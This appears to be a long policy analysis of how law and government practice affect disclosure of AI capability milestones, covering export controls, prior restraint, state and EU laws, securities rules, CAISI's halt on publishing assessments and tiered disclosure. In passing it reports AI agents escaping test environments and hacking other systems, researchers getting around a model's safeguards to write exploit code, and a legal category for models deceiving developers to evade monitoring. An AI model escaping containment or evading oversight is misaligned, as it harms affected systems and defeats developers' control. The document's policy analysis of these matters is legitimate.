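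The legal status of detailed test results is less clear. A list of every research task that a model failed, with records of its reasoning, might help another developer improve a similar model, so officials could argue that the list is necessary for development. A headline score would not meet that standard. The Commerce Department's rules also exclude most information that is already public.

In June 2026 the government interpreted these rules broadly. A Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used the model to write code that exploited software flaws. Anthropic had about 90 minutes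 to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationalities in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Of the things the government might control, Rozenshtein thinks the weights best fit the definition of technology, while dangerous outputs arguably fit and remote use of a model may not be an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubts that remote use is an export, because users who prompt the model and receive an answer never see its weights or source code. The Commerce Department might respond that a foreign company could train its own model on enough of those answers.

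The order covered the models but not statements about them, and Anthropic publicly disputed the danger while the order was in force. If it is doubtful that receiving a model's answer counts as an export, it is far more doubtful that reading a sentence about the model does. The President's emergency sanctions powers don't offer an easy alternative, because the Berman Amendment bars their use against "informational materials", which would naturally include a press release.

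The order may still make companies more willing to stay silent or delay an announcement when officials ask, even if no law requires it. The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days but reserved the right to reimpose it and set no criteria for doing so. Anthropic made commitments in return, and some of their terms remain undisclosed.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, sees similar pressure behind the government's reviews of models under Executive Order 14409. Participation is formally voluntary, but companies probably expect that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress speech the government disfavours, but that protection is of limited use to a company that would rather stay on good terms with the government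 than sue it.

### What a court would require

If the government asked a court to block an announcement, it would be seeking a prior restraint, which is an order that stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, and that presumption is hard to overcome.

The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1971. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them from publishing it. The Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers.

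The justices in the majority disagreed about how much harm would justify an order. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Justice Stewart required that disclosure "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice White was confident that releasing some of the documents would do substantial damage, but refused to stop the newspapers without a law from Congress authorising it. By contrast, an official needs only a reasonable expectation of damage to classify a document.

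White added that the government might still prosecute after publication. The Espionage Act would be the obvious law to use, but courts have generally applied it to defence information that the government closely guards, so it would be hard to apply to a company's own unclassified test result.

Eight years later the government did win an order. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine from printing the technical parts. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb would also take a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner.

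Warren gave several reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. Those documents were historical, while Morland's article concerned weapons that other countries might build. The Atomic Energy Act also specifically forbade anyone from disclosing Restricted Data if they had reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Finally, Warren thought it was worse to wrongly allow publication than to wrongly restrict it, because a court could later reverse the restriction but not a thermonuclear war.

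The decision is a weak precedent because no appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right. The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

### Whether a milestone is easier to suppress than a design

A government would usually find it harder to suppress a bare capability claim than Morland's design. Warren found no plausible reason why the public needed technical details about the bomb to debate nuclear policy. But voters can't properly debate whether companies should automate AI research without knowing whether they already have.

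The harm would also be less direct than from publishing a design, which saves a rival some of the work. News of a milestone helps a rival only if it believes the news and changes its plans. Stewart's standard of damage that will "surely" follow seems almost impossible to meet when the damage depends on another government's budget decisions. There is also no AI version of the Atomic Energy Act to strengthen the government's case.

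The government's best argument would rest on *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a government at war might stop a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops. These are bare facts with no technical content. Suppose the United States were at war, and a company planned to announce that its model had found a way into the enemy's air defences. A court might well stop the announcement, because the enemy could fix the flaw within hours and pilots relying on it might die.

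The statement "Our model now does most of our AI research" is far from that. To bring it within the exception, officials would probably need convincing evidence that the news would provoke an imminent attack, not just general fears about a race.

Companies may also have slightly less protection than newspapers. The Supreme Court gives commercial advertising less protection than political speech, and has suggested that the usual rule against prior restraint may not fully apply to advertising. A sales brochure for a new model might count as advertising, but a research team's report that it had automated its own work probably would not, because it concerns a major public issue.

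Timing would also be an obstacle. The government learned of Morland's article because the magazine asked the Energy Department to check its accuracy. A developer that posted a single sentence online would give no such warning.

### California's disclosure law

Some laws require developers to reveal what they might prefer to keep secret. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

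When one of these companies releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results. It must also publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. It does not have to publish a general account of what an unreleased model can do.

A separate, confidential duty covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments, but legislators removed that requirement. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

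The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits what developers have to report. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
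- evade the control of its developer or user

Automating AI research isn't on the list. A company whose model did most of its research might mention this when assessing the risk of losing control of the model, but the law doesn't require a separate report.

Developers must also report certain safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The state could learn something important about an unreleased model's abilities from such a report, though the report too would be exempt from public records requests.

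A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If CAISI had classified one of its results, the developer could therefore leave that result out without breaking the state law.

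The law lets a developer keep a milestone out of the news, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could not, for example, knowingly tell the public that its models were too weak to be dangerous when its own tests showed otherwise.

### New York, the European Union and the federal government

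New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version largely follows California's law, including its rules on public summaries, internal use and redactions. However, developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident and will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union puts more emphasis on informing regulators than California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and tell businesses that build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. For models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, developers must test for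 dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. They generally can't withhold trade secrets from the regulator, which must keep them confidential.

Most of these duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use will often fall outside the rules. But a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. So the Commission could know that a powerful model was coming, but not what the model could do.

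The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models in August 2026. A dispute over the research exemption may follow soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

European and American rules could also conflict. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, but it has no express exception for facts that a foreign government has classified. A European regulator could ask an American company for a test result that the company could not legally share.

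No general federal law in the United States requires developers to report their progress. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs and safety test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had also not settled whether to override the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. De Mooy describes a bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require transparency and independent audits. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes another, circulated by Anthropic, that would override some state laws.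 The company called that wording "not precise enough" and planned to rewrite it.

### What investors have a right to know

A publicly traded developer has further duties, but American securities law does not generally require it to announce important news immediately. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), it confirmed that investors can't sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud provision. A publicly traded developer might therefore keep a milestone secret for months. However, it would have to discuss trends likely to affect its finances in its regular reports, and stock exchanges generally expect companies to disclose major developments promptly.

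A company misleads investors if it warns that AI "may one day" do much of its research when a model already does, because the warning presents something that has happened as a mere possibility. It also misleads them if it announces a high score on one test but omits that the model failed on the work the test was supposed to represent. Such half-truths are fraudulent if the missing fact is material and the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly.

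Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter. If a new model had a 30% chance of raising a company's value by 20%, the expected gain would be 6%, which many investors would care about. But courts don't apply a fixed percentage, and they also consider the news alongside everything else investors know.

The standard is stricter when a company goes public. Its registration statement must disclose significant risks and known trends. If the statement omits a required material fact, Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a prediction that AI will automate the company's research by March is riskier in a prospectus than in a later report.

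Securities law can also delay an announcement that no secrecy law could stop. Before a company files for an initial public offering, regulators may treat publicity that excites investors as an illegal early offer of shares. The company may still publish the kind of factual information it regularly releases to customers. A first announcement that AI has replaced most of the company's researchers might not qualify, so its lawyers could well advise it to wait.

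The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to leave classified information out of their filings, under Rule 171 for share offerings and Rule 0-6 for later reports. The company instead files a statement from the responsible agency that the information is classified or that its classification is still being decided. A company can't use these rules to omit an unclassified milestone just because it considers the news sensitive. If the agency's statement became public, it could itself suggest that the company had achieved something secret.

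### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases.

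Like the American rules, the draft appears to control technical content rather than news of progress. A Chinese developer that announced a test score would not be exporting a listed technology, though sharing the training method with a foreign partner might count as an export. China's government has broader powers to keep progress secret under its state secrets law and its rules on "work secrets".

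### One milestone under all these rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large California developer finds that an unreleased model now does 80% of the company's AI research. The company trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, paid for the work with its own money, and plans to sell shares to the public later that year. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

| Rule | Could it stop the company from announcing the milestone? | Could it make the company disclose it? |
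|---|---|---|
| Executive-order classification | No, unless the result came from government work or classified information | No |
| Defence contract or clearance | Yes, if an agreement covered the work | To the agency, if the contract required it |
| Restricted Data | No | No |
| Invention secrecy | Only if a patent application were under a secrecy order and the statement revealed the invention | No |
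| Export controls | No, though they could restrict the weights and detailed technical records | No |
| Court order | Very unlikely in peacetime | Not without a separate legal duty |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the announcement must not mislead people about catastrophic risk | Only if it formed part of a risk summary, which would be confidential until release |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, with a similar ban on misleading statements | Much as in California |
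| EU AI Act | No | Mostly after the model reached the European market |
| Securities law | It might delay the announcement before the offering | Yes, if the prospectus would be misleading or incomplete without it |

Small changes to the facts would alter the answers. If the Defense Department had paid for the model, officials might be able to keep the milestone secret without going to court. If the company had no plans to sell shares, its strongest duty to tell the public would disappear.

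If the company chose to say nothing, California's Office of Emergency Services might receive a confidential summary by June, but the summary might not mention the milestone. Investors and the public might learn of it from the prospectus later in the year. Without the share sale, the public might hear nothing until the company released the model, when it would have to publish its risk assessments but not the 80% figure.

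## Government test results: the United States halt on publishing AI capability assessments

A government can keep its own test results secret much more easily than a company's, because it can simply instruct its staff, without a statute or court order. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. This is the clearest case so far of a government restricting news of AI progress, because those assessments contain almost no technical content.

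### What CAISI used to publish

CAISI's capability reports mostly concerned Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate these models and publish the results, as its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), noted in a 2025 report on DeepSeek. NIST later reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but was only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model and still behind the leading American ones.

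The last such report before the halt was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI tested the model in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. For this estimate, it combined scores from a suite of benchmarks and compared the best public American and Chinese models over time. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that the model did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science.

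Nearly all of this is progress information, namely a measured score and the size of a lead. The only method the report describes is the testing method, which a reader could use to run a similar test but not to build DeepSeek V4, whose weights anyone could download.

CAISI also tested American models before release, under agreements with their developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting. The public therefore learned about American models mostly when CAISI used them as a baseline for Chinese ones. The halt removed less information than its critics sometimes imply, and the main loss was an official estimate of the American lead.

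### What the executive order makes secret

The halt came a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order doesn't mention CAISI's reports. Its third section sets up a new system for assessing models but leaves much unspecified.

Section 3(a) directs several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order classifies the process but does not separately classify the threshold or a model's result, though either might reveal something about the tests. However, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified.

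The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, the phrase could refer to the choice of threshold alone. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy takes it to include the decision on each model (*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, 2026). That seems to be the common reading.

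Officials may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order gives no criteria, so an official could tell OpenAI how its model scored and refuse to tell a university. Hickok adds that some of the people who built a model may never learn how it scored, because they lack a security clearance.

Section 3(b) creates a voluntary framework and does not designate it as classified. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The government's access is subject to "nondisclosure requirements", most naturally read as stopping officials from leaking a company's secrets. But the finished framework is secret, so outsiders can't rule out that it also limits what the company may announce.

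Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer does not cover statements about models, but nothing in the order restricts such statements.

| Item | What the order provides | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | Classified | Officials have kept them secret |
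| The threshold for a covered model | No separate rule | Officials treat it as classified |
| A model's score on the government's tests | Officials may share it "as appropriate" | Neither side has to publish it |
| The voluntary framework | Not designated as classified | Officials have withheld it, partly on national security grounds |
| Whether a company took part | No rule | OpenAI announced that it had |
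| A developer's own test results | No rule | Developers still publish them |

A developer may therefore announce what it found in its own tests, unless it has agreed otherwise. But if the NSA told a company that its model had passed the threshold, the company might disclose classified information by repeating this, even if its own published scores supported the same conclusion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a less risky disclosure in September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, he revealed that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive".

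The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not include a finding that a model does most of its developer's research. As the Journal described it, the instruction to CAISI covered model assessments in general, so the halt was broader than the order.

### How the halt unfolded

CAISI was already losing influence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down a notice of CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the notice taken down while they completed the executive order.

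The same unnamed sources attributed the June instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The sources said the instruction would apply while the government implemented the order. Unlike a decision to classify, an instruction to stop publishing requires no finding of damage and no end date.

The halt had at least one exception. In July CAISI and its British counterpart released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model Moonshot launched on 16 July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyber capability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026). In a test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while leading American models did so with 20 of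 the flaws.

Those results favored American developers. If officials release only the comparisons their own country wins, readers will overestimate its lead. One report isn't enough to show that officials were choosing results this way, since the Action Plan called for reports on Chinese models and the British co-authors may have wanted to publish.

CAISI continued to test American models in private. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export order took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June. Officials apparently gave those results little weight. If CAISI had published even a summary, outsiders could have judged whether the models were dangerous enough to justify cutting off every user.

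Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The order's main deadlines passed that month and the reports did not resume, so the work of putting the order into effect may not explain the halt. By 8 November CAISI had no permanent director, and the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

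On 24 November CAISI asked for public comment on a draft document, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the President's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain by using it. CAISI can thus publish advice on how to measure capability while withholding its own measurements. Officials did the reverse with stealth aircraft, confirming the achievement but hiding the techniques.

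Officials still announce conclusions when it suits them. After AI companies made discoveries that bear on the security of encryption, Cairncross's office and two security agencies issued a joint statement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Yet eight large technology companies had joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. The one-sentence assessment gives outsiders little help in understanding why the move is urgent if the threat is not immediate and widespread.

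### The framework and the records suit

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, which left allied governments and most of the industry to guess at its contents. A White House official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

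Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms on which they take part and the legal authority for the programme. It expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

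The first release came within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything in the release's 132 pages. Marcus learned almost nothing from it except the names of two officials involved.

The second response was worse for the plaintiff. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes. An index describes the records without revealing their contents:

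- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

The messages begin on 25 June, five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were evidently approving who could use the most powerful models before they had finished writing the rules.

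The government relied partly on the exemption for classified national security information to withhold the framework, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This is hard to reconcile with what the official had implied in August, that the framework was unclassified. Either the official was mistaken, or someone classified all or part of it later. "Grave damage" is also an odd phrase, because it falls between the standards for Secret and Top Secret information. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims.

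The framework contains rules, so it is neither progress information nor technical content. The government could publish either the framework or the test results and keep the other secret. Most of the public dispute since August has been about the rules, although the halt on CAISI's reports more directly restricts what people can learn about AI progress.

### American testers before British ones

In September, Cairncross's office also sought to restrict an ally's testing, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AISI until American testers had examined them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official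 confirmed the request to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute, saying that only a set of American organisations had access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. That is compatible with the American policy if the American review of Astra came first.

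A request of this kind restricts information about AI progress earlier than a publication ban does, because the British institute can't report the abilities of a model it has never tested, either publicly or in a private warning to its government. The practical loss is small if the American review takes only a few weeks, but the request as reported included no deadline, and the British can't speed up the review.

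### Reasons for secrecy

The administration has given few reasons in public, so observers have had to infer most of them. Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. This is a good reason to hide the test questions and detailed results, but a much weaker reason to hide an overall score, since a hacker who reads that a model solved 76% of a secret test doesn't learn which attacks would go unnoticed.

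A columnist at Semafor sees the framework as a way to give the government a head start. For up to 30 days, agencies could use a new model to repair their own networks or plan operations against foreign ones, and they would want to keep their findings private. Publishing a score during that period could prompt a target to start looking for flaws. This argument for secrecy is much weaker once the developer releases the model and foreign governments can test it themselves. It never applied to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, whose models were already public.

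The third explanation is a struggle for control. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, and that the executive order had directed a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the President's AI agenda and that the administration works closely together. Rivalry would explain why the halt applied to CAISI in particular and covered all its assessments, when the order dealt only with cyber capabilities. The evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom were on the losing side.

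None of these reasons is the usual argument for secrecy, that news of success helps foreign rivals catch up. The halt would do little to prevent that anyway, because Chinese developers could still read Anthropic's own announcement of Mythos's abilities and the model results that OpenAI continued to publish throughout the autumn. They did lose access to an independent American check on those claims, but American voters and legislators had more use for that check than Chinese engineers did.

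### Objections and replies

In its complaint, Protect Democracy argues that secret rules prevent ordinary accountability, because Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Congress also needed the information to legislate. Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, appears to depend on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, so legislators had to consider extending them without knowing how the clearinghouse worked.

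The group also gives a safety example. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers outside the government began working on ways to prevent another escape, but they couldn't find out whether the official review tested for one. They risked duplicating the government's work or wrongly assuming that it covered this danger.

Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right called for the framework's release in September. The consumer group Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies objected for commercial reasons. People familiar with the plans had told Politico that the review would apply only to the most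 advanced American models, which should spare most small companies. But a small company with an ambitious new model can't tell in advance whether the model will exceed a secret threshold.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's reply that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret, which Protect Democracy had already conceded for the benchmarks. The administration has also stressed that the process is voluntary, and denied that it was overseeing all new models, in a statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. If companies could decline without consequences, the public would have a weaker claim to see the terms. But the export order against Anthropic, which came ten days after the President signed the executive order, gave other developers reason to doubt that they could.

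Critics often compare AI with cars and drugs, for which the government publishes crash-test results and approval criteria. Semafor's columnist answers that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no finished standard to hide. That is a fair reply to people who want an official safety rating, but it doesn't explain why CAISI should withhold a measured score, which can be published without judging whether a model is safe.

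OpenAI sided with CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibility. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the sophistication of the centre's tests. This suggests that at least one leading developer did not see government testing as a threat to its secrets, though OpenAI also benefits from having a friendly and technically competent reviewer.

Some observers think CAISI could gain influence and funding by working more closely with the White House, according to the Associated Press. Others fear that officials will alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Publishing the findings would make such interference easier to detect, because a developer or an outside laboratory could compare CAISI's figures with its own.

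### What Britain continues to publish

The UK AISI has continued to publish assessments of American models. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest cyberattack test (The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, 2026). The test, called Zero Energy, took five months to build and simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours without human help.

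The institute included the progress information a reader needs to interpret the result. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks, so the test doesn't show that a customer could break into a well-guarded company. But the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because both models had carried out original security research of a kind the institute had not seen before.

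Transformer reports that the UK AISI cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, has served as its interim director. The institute evidently still releases some findings and keeps others private, which undermines the claim that a government can't publish such findings without exposing sensitive work.

Limited funding may be part of the explanation. CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, and it has less than a third as many staff. That would explain fewer or slower reports but not an abrupt stop, particularly since CAISI was still running tests.

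The British example is weaker evidence that publication does no harm. Criminals can also read that an AI model took over a simulated company in an afternoon, and nobody has measured how many acted on it. Britain has less of a lead in AI to protect than the United States, so its officials may weigh the risk differently.

The UK AISI's publications also limit what an American halt can achieve. As long as the institute can test American models, anyone in Washington or Beijing can read in its reports what CAISI may not publish. The White House presented its September request as a way to secure American systems, and there is no public evidence that it meant to stop the UK AISI from publishing. But if American reviews became long enough to keep British testers from new models until after release, they would also cut off the main remaining source of early, independent government findings about those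 models' capabilities.

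## Partial disclosure: who is told, how much and when

Under tiered disclosure, different audiences get different amounts of information, or the same information at different times. Much of the practical argument about secrecy concerns choices like these. For example, the White House asked for American testers to see a new model before British ones. That request concerned the order of access, not whether anyone would publish the findings.

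Whoever controls the news of a milestone can independently choose who hears it, how much detail to give, when each audience hears, and what proof to provide. A company could tell the public today that a model does "more than half" of its research while giving only regulators the exact figure, or it could publish the exact figure after a six-month delay.

### Audience

The argument for telling only a few people is that some can act on the news without spreading it. Regulators may have the power to restrict a model, so an exact score is useful to them. Legislators with security clearances can change budgets and laws, although they can't tell voters why. An outside auditor can check the company's figure but usually can't do much more than publish an opinion. A testing institute in an allied country can warn its own government. Telling the public would inform everyone whom automated research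 might affect, but it would also inform every rival.

Anyone who knows a secret can leak it. METR (2026), which tests models for several competing developers, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what a non-public model can do, when METR will test it and which developer made it, and they refer to it by codename.

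METR has still had security failures. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data put an AI-written app online, and a flaw in the app silently switched off its login check for several days. An attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. METR (2026) also found that some sensitive model outputs had been accessible in principle, though it believes no attacker opened them.

Sharing with allied governments increases these risks, because each institute has its own staff and security. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes how the British and American institutes could decide what to share with an international network of similar bodies. They would ask whether the information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, they would share it. If either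 is yes, they would withhold it from the network but might still give it to a trusted ally. Otherwise, they would decide case by case.

| Default | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share | Testing standards, software for running tests, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Forecasts of future capabilities, detailed testing methods, test results once the model is public |
| Withhold from the network | Test results before release, early access to models, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, model weights |

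A score can therefore move from the third row to the second on the day a company releases its model. Thurnherr's reasons for withholding it earlier are that companies might stop cooperating and that leaked results could point competitors towards research they hadn't thought promising, which is the familiar worry about feasibility information. But members of the network would then get the result too late to prepare for the release, and a warning would be most useful to them before it. Private sharing between two governments partly solves this, but only for close allies.

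Detailed testing methods can also show a malicious user how to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, so an institute may sometimes do less harm by sharing a score than by explaining the method behind it.

### Detail

A developer can report only the band a figure falls in, such as 25% to 50% or 50% to 75%. Legislators can decide whether automated research needs a new law without knowing whether the figure is 62% or 68%, but a competitor could use exact monthly figures to work out how fast the company is improving. Bands hide the least when a figure crosses a boundary. If the published band changes from the first to the second in June, everyone knows the figure passed 50% at about that time.

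When an estimate falls near the boundary between two bands, a company can also choose the band it prefers to report. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote privately that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. The public sentence was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

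The choice of measure can matter more than the width of the band. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR later found Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both figures could be right, since the second comes from informal polls and interviews, and faster individual work doesn't speed up every step of building a model. But a company that could publish only one would give a very different impression depending on which it chose.

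Governments can also limit detail by publishing a threshold but keeping secret how they chose it or how they test for it, as the United States does in its export rules. Under Executive Order 14409, however, officials have kept both the threshold and the tests secret.

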